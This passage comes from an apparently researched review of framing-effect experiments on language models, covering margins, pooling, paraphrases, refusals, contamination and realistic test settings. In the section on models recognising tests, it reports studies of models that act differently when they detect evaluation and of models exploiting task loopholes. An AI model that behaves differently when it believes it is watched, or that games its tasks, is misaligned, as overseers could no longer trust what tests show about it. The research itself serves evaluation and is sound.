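| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The choice of margin matters a great deal for the results with cards, but no reasonable margin would change the verdict for those without. Only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two passed at the 10-point margin. None of the 24 results in the table would have passed at 5 points, and six would have passed at 15. The interval for GPT-4.1 with four cards ran from 0.3 to 9.4 points, so its gap is both statistically different from zero and within the 10-point margin.

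### Why the cards do not show that information cures framing

The cards reduced the gap in every case except GPT-4o-mini with four cards, or 17 of 18 cases. Part of the drop when cards were introduced may come from the format, since models without cards answered immediately, while models with cards first had a turn to choose them. The format was the same with two cards as with four. Between two and four cards, the gap shrank by 7 to 13 points in four models but grew by 8 points in Qwen3 and 30 in GPT-4o-mini.

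The cards also favoured the safe option. In the outbreak scenario, the safe programme takes effect immediately and has mild, well-documented side effects, while the gamble takes about two weeks to work and has unknown side effects if everyone receives it. Only the card on benefits gave a reason to gamble, and the models mostly chose other cards. When GPT-4.1 could open at most two cards, it opened the reliability card in 92% of runs and the worst-case card in 89%.

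One-sided cards can shrink a framing gap without making a model less sensitive to the frame. Under gain wording, the models already chose the safe option in 83% to 100% of runs without cards, so that rate had little room to rise. The rate under loss wording had much more room, so any argument against the gamble would narrow the gap.

Odds show this more clearly than percentages. Suppose loss wording always divides the odds of a safe choice by 8. A model that chooses the safe option 90% of the time under gain wording has odds of 9 to 1, which fall to about 1.1 to 1, or 53%. A model at 99% has odds of 99 to 1, which fall to about 12 to 1, or 93%. The gap is 37 points for the first model and 6 for the second, although the frame has the same effect on the odds. In Chandramouli and Gernand's regression, loss wording divided Gemini's odds by about 8 both without cards and with four, while its gap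 in the main comparison fell from 27 points to 7. Huang fits a similar statistical model to each set of answers to distinguish a language model that ignores the frame from one whose preference is too strong for the frame to overturn.

The study also included 198 students, who read the original scenarios and decided how many cards to open. When they opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 19 percentage points more often in the gain scenarios than in the loss scenarios. When they opened more, their choices did not clearly differ between the two. But the outbreak and fund scenarios always came first and had gain wording, and students opened fewer cards as the survey went on, so topic, fatigue and interest could each explain the pattern.

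### How pooling changes the verdict

The original plan was to pool all versions, including paraphrases. With pooling, GPT-4.1 was within the threshold with two or more cards. GPT-4o was within it with three or more, though it never qualified in the main comparison. In all, 6 of the 18 results with cards qualified, compared with 2 in the main comparison.

This happened because only the original scenarios had paraphrases, so they carried three times the weight of the mirrored ones. With two cards, GPT-4.1 had a gap of about 0 points in the original scenarios and 22 in the mirrored ones. The average is 11 with equal weights, but (3 × 0 + 22) / 4, or about 5, with weights of three to one. Pooling also doubled the number of runs, which narrowed the intervals and made the threshold easier to meet.

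Pooling also partly defeats the purpose of the mirrored scenarios, because the outbreak then appears three times as often with gain wording as with loss wording. Chandramouli and Gernand were right to make the balanced comparison their main one and to publish the pooled one as well.

### One outbreak behind much of the remaining gap

Nearly all of the 22 points came from a single text. When the outbreak scenario stated that "400 people will die for certain", GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 66 of 90 runs with cards, and GPT-4o in 59 of 90. In every other scenario, both models chose the safe option at least 96% of the time. Excluding the outbreak scenario, their gaps with cards were at most 3 points.

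The outbreak scenario closely resembles Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, so the models may have been completing a familiar passage. Or they may have been reacting to the mention of death, which the other topics lack. They may also have been responding to a slight difference in what the two versions state, since the gain version mentions only the 200 people who are saved. The study's results don't distinguish between these explanations. Testing the models on a new story about deaths that doesn't resemble the disease problem would help.

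The difficult scenario varied by model. GPT-4o-mini chose the safe option least often in the reserve fund scenario with loss wording, in 19 of 90 runs, compared with 40 of 90 for the outbreak.

Four topics can establish little about stories in general. Over all its runs with cards, GPT-4.1 had a gap of 27 points for the outbreak, 1 for the storm and 0 for the other two, an average of 7. Treating every run as independent gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 10 points. Resampling the four topics instead gives about 0 to 20, because a random draw may include the outbreak three times or not at all. Even that interval is too narrow to trust with so few topics. Chandramouli and Gernand resampled runs, and they state that their intervals mainly reflect variation between runs on these prompts.

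### Gaps that move with the wording

The paraphrases kept the numbers and the frame but changed the sentences. In the storm scenario, for example, the versions included "400 units are lost for certain", "will definitely be lost" and "exactly 400 units will be lost for certain". Without cards, the gap differed between such versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. With 60 runs per frame, chance could easily explain a difference of 7 points but not one of 50. A researcher who used only one version could have reported a large effect or a much smaller one for the same model.

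With cards, the differences were at most 12 points in four models and 20 in Gemini, but still 35 to 48 in GPT-4o-mini. Some of the paraphrases may have changed the meaning as well as the style. For example, "exactly" rules out the reading "at least 400", which Mandel proposed as an explanation for the human effect. Because the mirrored scenarios had no paraphrases, the study can't show how much each topic's gap varies with the wording.

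One remedy is to compare the effect of the frame with the effect of paraphrases that have no intended frame. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) does this for prompts that combine two conflicting instructions of equal authority. Changing how the prompt combined the instructions shifted the answers by an average of 0.283, compared with 0.032 for paraphrases, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions of answers) to 1 (no overlap). But the paraphrases changed only the phrase connecting the two instructions, so their effect was likely to be small. A fair baseline should change about as much of the text as the frame does.

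Recording how far the probabilities moved also helps. In Hwang and colleagues' test, vivid rewrites changed no more of Llama 3.1 8B's decisions than plain paraphrases did. But vivid rewrites changed the decision and moved the model's probability of choosing an option by at least 15 points in 9% of cases, compared with 1% for paraphrases. The paraphrases had mostly tipped nearly tied decisions, whereas many of the vivid rewrites had a real influence. The contrast was much weaker in the other two models. The vivid rewrites also always favoured the option the model had not originally chosen, while the paraphrases favoured neither.

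### Answers that do not choose

A model may answer "uncertain", refuse, or write something that names no option, and the result depends on how the researcher handles these replies. In Zhang and colleagues' main test, the change rate is 32.4% if changes to or from "uncertain" are included, and 0.63% if only reversals between "yes" and "no" count.

Refusals cause a similar problem. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to vote in an imaginary ballot of all humanity. Anyone who picks A survives, and anyone who picks B dies unless enough others pick B too. One prompt stressed the voter's own survival, and the other mentioned that everyone survives if most people choose B. Each model answered each prompt 20 times:

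| Prompt | Chose A | Chose B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own survival | 1,472 | 70 | 98 |
| Everyone's survival | 346 | 1,128 | 166 |

Wang and Zhang counted refusals and other unusable replies in the total, which gives a gap of 64.5 points between the two prompts in the share choosing B. Excluding those replies raises the gap to 72 points. Including them but measuring the share choosing A gives 68.7. Whether unusable replies are counted matters most for models that refuse often. Anthropic's Claude models never chose B under the first prompt and never chose A under the second, but failed to choose in more than a quarter of the runs. Their gap is 71 points with those replies included and 100 without them.

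Depending on what the missing answers would have been, the overall gap could be anywhere from 58.5 to 74.6 points. The effect is large even at the low end, so the missing answers don't threaten the conclusion. However, all 3,280 answers concern a single story, in which the safe choice was always labelled A. The two prompts are also not quite equivalent, because the second leaves out what happens if the vote is tied.

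Missing answers can matter more when an effect is small. In a run of Chun and Elkins's test at temperature 0.7, emotional statements appeared to lower Mistral 7B's rate of favourable decisions by 2.6 points. But the model gave no usable answer to 24.6% of the neutral prompts and 17.8% of the emotional ones. That difference alone could have produced the effect, so Chun and Elkins call the result suggestive. Refusals can also hide a preference, because a model that refuses selectively may in practice favour one group over another (*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, 2026). Huang recorded refusals separately from replies that reached no clear decision, and kept two dilemmas that triggered refusals out of the main analysis.

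### The minimum a study should report

A reader should be able to find at least the following in any framing study:

- the number of base scenarios, wordings per frame and runs of each prompt, as separate figures, with the temperature and whether the model reasoned before answering
- the framing gap for every scenario as well as the average, with each topic given equal weight in each frame
- the change rate next to the repeat disagreement for the same prompts
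- a confidence interval that treats the scenario as the unit, or a plain statement that the result applies only to the scenarios tested
- the gap under each paraphrase and each order of the options
- for any claim that the frame has no effect, a margin chosen before the test, the reason for it, and the tightest margin that the data support
- the number of answers of every kind under each frame, including "uncertain", refusals and unusable replies, and the result with the missing answers counted each way

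Most of this requires no extra model calls, because the researcher already has the answers. New scenarios and paraphrases take work to write and check, but a study with a limited budget should prioritize them over more runs of the same prompts.

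## Do results from fictional stories hold in real use?

In most of these tests, a model makes a decision about a fictional outbreak, flood or robbery. Researchers invent new stories because a model may have seen the classic experiments in training and may repeat the usual answer instead of making a choice. But the plot of an invented story can affect a decision as much as the frame does, and a model may respond differently to a person with a real problem.

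### Tests that models have seen before

Many studies copy the wording and order of a published psychology test, so a model may reproduce text from its training data. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a review of research that treats language models as participants in psychology experiments, calls this a significant shortcoming. It recommends keeping a test's structure but changing its wording, characters, order and actions, or using software to generate new versions.

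Recall of training data could widen or narrow a model's framing gap. Discussions of the disease problem report what most people chose, and a model that repeats those answers will have a large gap. The same discussions also explain that the two versions are equivalent, and a model that has learned this may answer consistently. Hagendorff and colleagues cite several studies in which human-like biases largely disappeared from newer models. This could be because the newer models reason better or because the tests leaked into their training data. A small gap on a famous problem is therefore weak evidence that a model resists framing elsewhere.

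Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, measured how well 21 models knew four psychological questionnaires. They gave each model the name of a questionnaire and the number of a question, asked for the text, and scored how close its meaning was to the original. The average similarity was 0.31, while a short definition of the trait that the question measures would have scored about 0.32. GPT-5 scored 0.56. When the researchers hid the key word in each question, GPT-5 supplied it 79% of the time, against an average of 39%.

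Han and colleagues conclude that contamination is widespread, partly because the models could match almost every question to the right trait and could often choose answers that produced a requested score. Those two results are weaker evidence of recall, because someone who has never seen a personality test can tell that a question about being "reserved" concerns extraversion and can work out how an extravert would answer. The results from asking models to fill in missing words and to write out questions from their numbers are better evidence, and they suggest that recall varies greatly between models.

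The same method would work for framing tests. A researcher could give a model the first sentence of the disease problem, which mentions the 600 people, and see whether the model supplies the two programmes and the one-in-three chance.

### How new a story has to be

Changing the names and numbers in a known problem may not stop a model from recalling the answer. The outbreak scenario in Chandramouli and Gernand's study is worded differently from the original, but it still puts 600 people at risk and offers an option that saves a third of them for certain. It produced much of the gap that remained in two of their models. Ong (2024), in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, suggests that memorised answers may explain why models often fail after a trivial change to a known task. A model may repeat a memorised answer when it no longer fits the question, as GPT-3 did with the nonsensical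 version of the bat-and-ball puzzle.

A model is less likely to recognize a known problem if the plot is new, and less likely still if the structure is new too. For *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne wrote original stories with three options instead of the usual two. Recognition is still possible, though. In one reply to a version that contained only mathematics, OpenAI's o3 mentioned prospect theory by name. The model can't have seen that exact problem before, but terms such as "reference point" may have revealed what kind of problem it was.

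Researchers can't tell whether a story is new to a model by reading it. They can test the same model on the famous problem, a close copy and a story that only loosely resembles it, and measure how much its answers differ between framings in each. A gap that stays about the same across all three probably doesn't depend on recall. If the gap falls from 60 points to 15 as the stories become less like the original, recall is a likely cause, though the change of subject could be another. Asking the model in a separate conversation what the story reminds it of also helps. Once a story is online, it may no longer be new to the next model, because developers may include it in the training text.

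### One game told in 6,000 stories

Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, tested how much the story itself matters by telling one game in thousands of ways. The game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 3, they get 3 | You get 0, they get 5 |
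| You defect | You get 5, they get 0 | You get 1, they get 1 |

A player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). Yet both players get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The researchers told the models to ignore any future dealings, so a purely self-interested player would always defect.

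Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote the stories. Each combined one of ten topics, such as business or sport, with a relationship (allies, enemies or neutral) and a real or imaginary world. Llama wrote 100 stories for each of the 60 combinations, or 6,000 in total. The characters in real-world stories had to be actual people who could plausibly have dealt with each other. The stories described the outcomes in words and left out the payoff table, to make a model less likely to follow a memorised pattern.

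GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 itself then read every story twice in fresh conversations, with the labels A and B swapped the second time. This is how often they cooperated:

| Stories | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real world | 59% | 53% | 47% |
| Imaginary world | 59% | 57% | 48% |
| Allies | 72% | 65% | 54% |
| Neutral | 61% | 53% | 49% |
| Global politics, 21st century | 70% | 74% | 75% |
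| Global politics, 5th century | 58% | 50% | 41% |
| Sporting events | 50% | 44% | 26% |

On average, the models behaved about the same whether a story was set in the real world or an imaginary one, but some kinds of story showed large differences. In stories about allies in fifth-century politics, GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time in the real world and 37% in an imaginary one, and the other two models showed a similar drop. A researcher who had tested only those stories would have concluded that models behave very differently in fiction.

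The three models also agreed much more often in some settings than in others. All three made the same choice in 88% of stories about allies in twenty-first-century politics, but in only 43% of those about twentieth-century allies.

Much of this variation was systematic. A statistical model given only the topic, relationship, world and order of the options predicted 70% to 74% of the decisions correctly, compared with at most 59% for always guessing the more common choice. The language models sometimes identified a story as a prisoner's dilemma, but their choices varied just as much in those cases.

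Swapping the labels changed the decision in 15% of stories for Claude and Llama and 21% for GPT-4o. The models usually chose cooperation less often when it was the second option. Some of these decisions would probably have changed on a second run of the same prompt, so the order and labels may account for only part of those figures.

The 6,000 stories may not all contain the same game. In the paper's sample story, the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each choose between strict and flexible loan conditions. If both choose strict conditions, they have moderate success in promoting economic stability. If only the World Bank chooses flexible ones, its reputation gets a short-term boost. In a prisoner's dilemma, that boost has to be worth more to the World Bank than the shared success, but many readers would value the shared success more. A model that cooperates here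 may therefore be pursuing its character's interests as the story describes them.

Llama may also have made defection sound more tempting in the sport stories than in the diplomacy ones. If so, some of the differences between topics are due to different payoffs. People could check this by reading the stories and ranking the four outcomes without knowing the intended order.

Comparing allies with enemies changes the situation itself, so it doesn't test framing. Robinson and Burden still show convincingly that a few stories can give a misleading picture of how cooperative a model is.

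### A coach, a career and a border

Payne varied the frame as well as the story. Each of seven stories offered a safe option worth half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point, and a 25% chance of two points. All three are worth half a point on average. Payne's five models answered each version 25 times. The table combines their answers:

| Story | Chose the safe option, gain frame | Chose the safe option, loss frame |
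|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 89% | 8% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Maritime crisis | 55% | 24% |
| Border dispute, in French | 40% | 25% |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Trade route | 82% | 88% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |

Across the stories, the framing gap ranges from about 80 points in the human direction to about 45 points in the opposite direction. Payne reasonably argues that models can't simply be repeating a lesson from the literature, such as "gamble when you are losing", because that would have produced the same pattern in every story.

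However, the stories' two versions differ in their facts. In the gain version of the championship story, the score is tied with two minutes left, so the safe option is sensible because a guaranteed half-point lead would probably win the game. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, and the safe option only stops the deficit from growing by half a point. GPT-4o rejected it because it could not close the deficit. The boldest option couldn't either, since at best it stops the deficit from growing by two points, but a coach who is 15 points down has little to lose by gambling. This story's difference between versions, the largest in the experiment, is therefore closer to a positive control, which checks that the model responds to changed facts, than to a framing effect.

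The career story has the same problem. Its loss version describes widespread layoffs in a declining industry, which is a good reason to accept a guaranteed job. Its gain version describes promising new fields and mentions no layoffs.

The border and maritime stories are better matched, because both versions of each open with the same account of another state's forces occupying disputed territory. The models were much more likely to send their own forces when the text described this as a threat than when it described an opportunity. But the threat version also warns that the territory could be lost for good, so the two versions still differ in more than wording.

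Payne then removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same options in mathematical notation. The framing effect vanished. Both models almost always declared the options equally good, and when Payne required a choice, they took the certain one every time. Payne concludes that the bias lies in the language of the stories. The models' quoted replies suggest another explanation, because they treat the decision maker as risk-neutral. For such a decision maker, options with the same average outcome are equally good by definition. Removing the stories therefore also ruled out preferences about risk, which framing must influence to have an effect.

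### Varying the plot but not the decision

A researcher can keep a result from depending on one plot by changing everything in the story except the decision. The 90 boxes in the invented archive story could instead be paintings in a museum, hives on a bee farm or hard drives in a laboratory. The same events could appear in a news report, an office email, a folk tale or a message from a worried employee to a chatbot.

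Ten settings and four genres make 40 stories, or 160 prompts with two frames and two orders. The gain and loss versions of each story should share the same names, setting and genre. If software draws new names for each prompt, the measured framing gap can include the effect of changing "Margaret" to "Dmitri".

Stories generated in large batches can be repetitive. When Robinson and Burden asked Llama for 20 at a time, it often returned fewer or began to reuse characters and plots. They switched to batches of ten. After each batch, Llama summarised every story in one line, and the next prompt included all the summaries so far with an instruction to write something meaningfully different. This worked much better, though a model's training may still keep it from writing certain kinds of story. It is also better to test a different model from the one that wrote the stories, because Llama may respond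 unusually to stories it wrote.

The researcher can leave out one setting at a time and recalculate the average gap. If leaving out the museum reduces the gap from 12 points to 4, the result mainly reflects the museum setting. Comparing genres shows whether the gap also appears outside obvious fiction. If it appears in the folk tales but not in the office emails, it may matter little to a company that only handles emails.

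### When a model recognises a test

Most people in framing experiments know that no lives are at stake, and a model may recognize this too. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures whether models can tell tests from ordinary use, explains why this could bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it recognizes a test, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

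There is good evidence that models can often tell when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a simple classifier tried to separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of six models. It scored above 0.7 for every model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of how models exploit loopholes in their tasks, found that leading models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test, though it notes that they may recognise a test without mentioning it.

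It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested also refused more requests and got higher safety scores. It also cites experiments in which altering a model's internal signal of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that a reasoning model's remark about being tested had little effect on what it did. Another study it cites found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, and that a model can be strong in one and weak in the other.

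These findings mostly concern safety tests, where a model may look more cautious than it is. A framing test is partly protected from this problem because it compares two prompts. If recognising a test makes a model 10 points more cautious in both frames, the framing gap stays the same. But a model might recognise a framing test in particular and deliberately answer consistently. If it does so in half of the test runs, the measured gap will be half the gap in ordinary use.

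A model can recognise that a story is invented without concluding that it is being tested, because people often give chatbots invented stories for ordinary reasons, such as writing a novel or preparing a lesson. A researcher could test the effect of fiction separately by adding one sentence to both frames of the same story, such as "This is for a short story I'm writing" or "I have to tell my manager by five o'clock." If the difference between the model's answers to the two frames is the same with either sentence, results from fiction are more likely to apply to real requests. *Framing the Game* doesn't isolate this effect, because its imaginary worlds changed the characters and events as well as whether the story was real.

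### Saying and doing

A model that chooses to run the sprinklers in a story about a frost doesn't have to carry out that choice. Economists distinguish what people say they would choose (stated preferences) from the preferences inferred from their actual choices (revealed preferences), and the two often differ.

Researchers draw the line between a model's stated and revealed preferences in different places. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) defines a stated preference as a general principle that a model endorses, and a revealed preference as its choice in a detailed scenario. By that standard, every framing test in this field measures revealed preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) is stricter and requires a model to carry out the task it picks. Twenty models from ten companies chose between tasks, such as long and short versions of the same task, and then did the work. They chose the short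 version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and all 20 had similar preferences among questions and occupational tasks.

That method would suit a framing test. A researcher could tell a model that there are 20 tedious forms to fill in and offer it a choice. In the gain frame, it can be spared exactly 10 forms for certain or take a one-in-two chance of being spared all 20. In the loss frame, it must fill in exactly 10 forms for certain or take a one-in-two chance of having to fill in all 20. The software would then draw the outcome, and the model would fill in any forms it had not been spared. The test would show whether frames affect choices that determine what the model does next, even if boredom means nothing to it.

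### Studies closer to real use

Four studies come closer to the ways people and companies use models, but they don't all test framing:

| Study | What differs between the versions | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology exam questions (2026) | A false expert opinion, a hint or a misleading fact | Pressure and misleading information |
| Simulated patients (2026) | The patient insists on a wrong diagnosis and stresses the facts that fit it | Mostly pressure, with some selective emphasis |
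| Price negotiations (2025) | The seller opens with a high price | Anchoring by an opponent |
| Vote on survival (2026) | The description of the voting rule | Framing, with imperfectly matched versions |

*Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the radiology study by Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues at the University of Toronto. Ten models answered 400 exam questions, half of them with images. Without misleading text, they got 84.8% of the text-only questions right. Accuracy fell to 63.7% with a confident, expert-like statement added, to 74.7% with a suggestion that the more sophisticated answer was preferable, and to 80.4% with a prominent but misleading fact.

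On questions with images, accuracy fell from 59.5% to between 14.6% and 19.9%. Guessing among the four answers would have given 25%, so the models must often have followed the misleading text to a wrong answer rather than just become confused. Telling them to look for misleading cues, or showing them an example of the mistake, recovered only part of the lost accuracy. These are serious failures for a medical tool, but the prompts contained false or misleading claims that the original questions did not, so a model could be unaffected by gain–loss wording and still fail this test.

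*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, by Zuo, Wan and Wang, uses more realistic patients. GPT-4o-mini played patients with symptoms from 1,273 medical exam cases, and six models questioned them over three rounds before choosing a diagnosis or treatment. In one condition, the patients described their case neutrally. In the other, they believed a particular wrong answer and emphasized the facts that supported it, though they still mentioned those against it.

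Accuracy fell by 39 points for GPT-3.5 (from 64% to 25%), by 8.5 for GPT-4o and by 7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Between 47% and 81% of the wrong answers matched the patient's belief, compared with the roughly one third expected if the extra mistakes had been random. The reasoning model o1-mini lost only about 2 points, from 87.2% to 85.1%.

Zuo and colleagues also had o1-mini make the final decision after another model had held the conversation. With biased patients, this raised accuracy by 10 to 39 points for five of the six models but lowered GPT-4o's slightly, to 72.8%. When o1-mini questioned such patients itself, it reached 85.1%, so some of the lost accuracy probably came from the questions GPT-4o asked or the replies it wrote before the final decision.

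Selective emphasis is a kind of framing in the everyday sense. To isolate it, the researchers would need patients who stress the same symptoms but never name a diagnosis. The study tested only models from 2024 or earlier, so its figures may overstate the problem in current models.

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models haggle over 161 items from online listings. In some runs, they told the seller to start above its target price. In one negotiation over a flat, the seller's target was $2,550 a month and the buyer's was $1,530. The models settled on $2,150 when the seller opened at $2,550, and on $2,450 when it opened at $2,750.

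Across the four pairs of models, a high opening offer raised the final price by an average of 26% to 44% of the distance between the two targets. (These percentages are calculated from results the researchers report on a utility scale.) Warning the buyer about the tactic reduced the increase by between a sixth and a half. In 32 of 50 negotiations between copies of GPT-4o, the buyer reported greater satisfaction after the high opening than after the ordinary one, even though the high opening tended to raise the price.

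Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning protects against anchoring, but their results are mixed. Without a warning, o1 lost as much from the high opening as GPT-4o did. QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, lost less than Qwen2.5. With a warning, each reasoning model did better than its conversational counterpart, and QwQ lost nothing on average.

In a negotiation, a buyer may also reasonably infer from a high opening price that the seller won't accept much less, and so offer more. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) found that copies of GPT-4 tended to propose a price midway between the last two offers. Under that rule, a higher opening price leads to a higher final price even if the buyer's view of the item's value never changes.

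Only Wang and Zhang, in their vote on survival, kept the underlying choice roughly constant and changed how they described it. However, their prompts omit different information. The first states that anyone who picks A survives, but not that B voters survive if enough people join them. The second states that everyone survives if most people pick B, but readers have to infer that A is always safe.

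The wording also gives information about the other voters, so in a vote like this, changing an answer when the wording changes isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who assumes that everyone reads the same prompt may reasonably expect more votes for B when the text mentions everyone surviving, and B is safer when more people choose it.

An exploratory analysis in the paper's appendix compares replies with and without visible reasoning. The gap between the prompts was 76 points without visible reasoning and 25 with it, mainly because the replies with reasoning rarely chose B under either prompt. The two sets of replies may come from different models, so the reasoning isn't necessarily the cause of the smaller gap.

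The one framing test of the four is therefore the least realistic, since nobody will ask a chatbot how to vote in a ballot of all humanity. The medical and negotiation studies have more realistic settings, but they change the information the model receives. Zhang and colleagues' advice prompts come closest so far to combining a realistic setting with a change of frame alone, though their users were also invented. The frame still changed about a third of the recommendations after the researchers rewrote the prompts in a conversational style. A closer test would start with real messages to a chatbot, used with the senders' permission, and rewrite only the sentence that contains the frame.

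## What in the model or the prompt produces the effect?

In Zhang and colleagues' study, the frame's effect on the advice could come from the models' training text, from the later training that turned them into chatbots, or from the way the prompt states its numbers. Depending on the cause, developers could change the training text or the later training, or software could rewrite the prompt.

### Three explanations and their predictions

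| Explanation | How it would produce the effect | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | In pretraining, the initial training on text, the model learns which choices usually follow which wordings | Models built on the same pretrained model have similar biases, however developers fine-tune them |
| Fine-tuning | Example answers or human ratings reward different answers to different wordings | Models fine-tuned on the same data have similar biases, whatever pretrained model they started from |
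| Wording of quantities | The prompt gives one number and leaves the model to work out the other | The effect shrinks when the prompt gives both numbers, with no change to the model |

All three explanations can be true of the same model. Wording affects a model only if training has made the model sensitive to it. The last explanation is therefore about what triggers the effect, and the other two are about where it comes from.

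### Stating both probabilities

Zhang and colleagues tested two remedies on the three models and 32 scenarios from their smaller experiment, with 1,152 gain–loss pairs for each remedy.

One remedy stated both the 60% chance of a positive outcome and the 40% chance of no positive outcome, where the original sentence gave only one. The other kept the original sentence and added an instruction to identify both probabilities and disregard the wording.

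| Prompt | Recommendation changed between frames | Reversed between yes and no | Increase in risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probability | 34.2% | 0.52% | 0.363 |
| One probability, with the instruction | 22.8% | 1.56% | 0.154 |
| Both probabilities | 6.7% | 0.35% | −0.010 |

Answers to identical prompts differed 7.1% of the time. Stating both probabilities removed all of the measurable change above that baseline, while the instruction removed only about two fifths of it.

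The models, scenarios and odds were the same in every row, which suggests that the effect comes from how the prompt states the odds. Giving the model the second probability worked much better than telling it to work that probability out, even though a model can easily subtract 60 from 100. The answer format may have weakened the instruction, though. It put the recommendation first and a brief explanation last, so a conversational model such as GPT-4o-mini could not write out the missing probability before it answered.

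The 6.7% is also less surprising than it looks, because the gain and loss versions are identical once both probabilities are in the sentence. Identical prompts can get different answers only by chance, so any model's change rate would have been close to its repeat disagreement. The experiment shows that software can remove the effect by rewriting the prompt, but it can't show that a model ignores the frame when it has both numbers, because the rewritten prompts no longer have different frames.

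A harder test would give both numbers in both versions but vary the emphasis, for example by putting the chance of failure first in one of them. DeKay found that people still show a framing effect of about 10 points on disease-type problems when each option has a complete description.

The result also does not identify where the effect comes from. A model would answer two identical prompts alike whether it learned its response to wording in pretraining or in fine-tuning. The view that frames carry information predicts the same result, since the rewritten sentence removes any clue in the speaker's choice of words.

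### Consistent advice can still be bad advice

A model can answer equivalent questions consistently and still decide badly, because decision quality depends on whether the answer is good for the person asking. A model that advised against every action, including a safe treatment that nearly always works, would have a change rate of zero, as would a model that always answered "uncertain". Zhang and colleagues distinguish consistency from decision quality, and note that most of their scenarios don't specify enough about the user's preferences to have a correct answer.

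Any remedy for framing effects may have made the model consistently wrong or stopped it from committing to an answer. When the remedy was to state both probabilities, the recommendation still differed in 77 of the 1,152 pairs and reversed between "yes" and "no" in four, so the models weren't giving one fixed answer. But they could have answered "uncertain" more often than before, and the change rate would not show it.

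The objection applies more strongly to the instruction, because it also required the models to state what was missing if they lacked necessary information. Some of the improvement could therefore come from models answering "uncertain" under both frames.

Each scenario appears with four different chances of success, which provides a positive control. A useful adviser should recommend the action more often as the chance rises. If a remedy lowers how often recommendations change between frames but leaves this trend intact, it has reduced the model's sensitivity to wording without reducing its sensitivity to the odds.

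### Pretraining or fine-tuning?

To separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped the fine-tuning datasets of two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Developers had fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers fine-tuned each pretrained model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds, producing twelve models.

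They then scored every model on 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' tests, and measured how far apart the models' sets of scores were:

| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| Fine-tuning data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Random assignment | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

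Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. Pretraining does predict a model's pattern of biases better than fine-tuning data does, but models grouped by pretraining still overlap heavily with other groups. The distances between bias patterns were only 11% smaller within groups than between them when the researchers sorted models by pretraining, and 4% smaller when they sorted by fine-tuning data.

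Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Before any fine-tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03 on one measure of it, which is almost no bias. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. After the swap, most models kept the direction associated with their pretrained model. These results suggest that fine-tuning brought out the bias and that the pretrained model largely determined its direction.

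This could explain the puzzling result in Cheung and colleagues' study, where the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had a strong omission bias and the text-only version did not. A text-only model can show no bias and still have a tendency that fine-tuning later brings out. Itzhak and colleagues call this tendency a latent bias, but they assume it exists and do not measure it directly.

The study's design limits this conclusion in two ways. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in training text, so effects attributed to pretraining could also come from those differences. The researchers did find the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned, which supports the conclusion. The retrained models were also imperfect copies of the original fine-tuned models, partly because the researchers used a training method that needs less compute and a much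 smaller version of Flan. The average bias scores of the retrained and original models correlated at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

The main experiment also used example answers and no human ratings, so it didn't test the preference training that Maier suspected of causing the omission bias. Framing was only one of the 32 biases.

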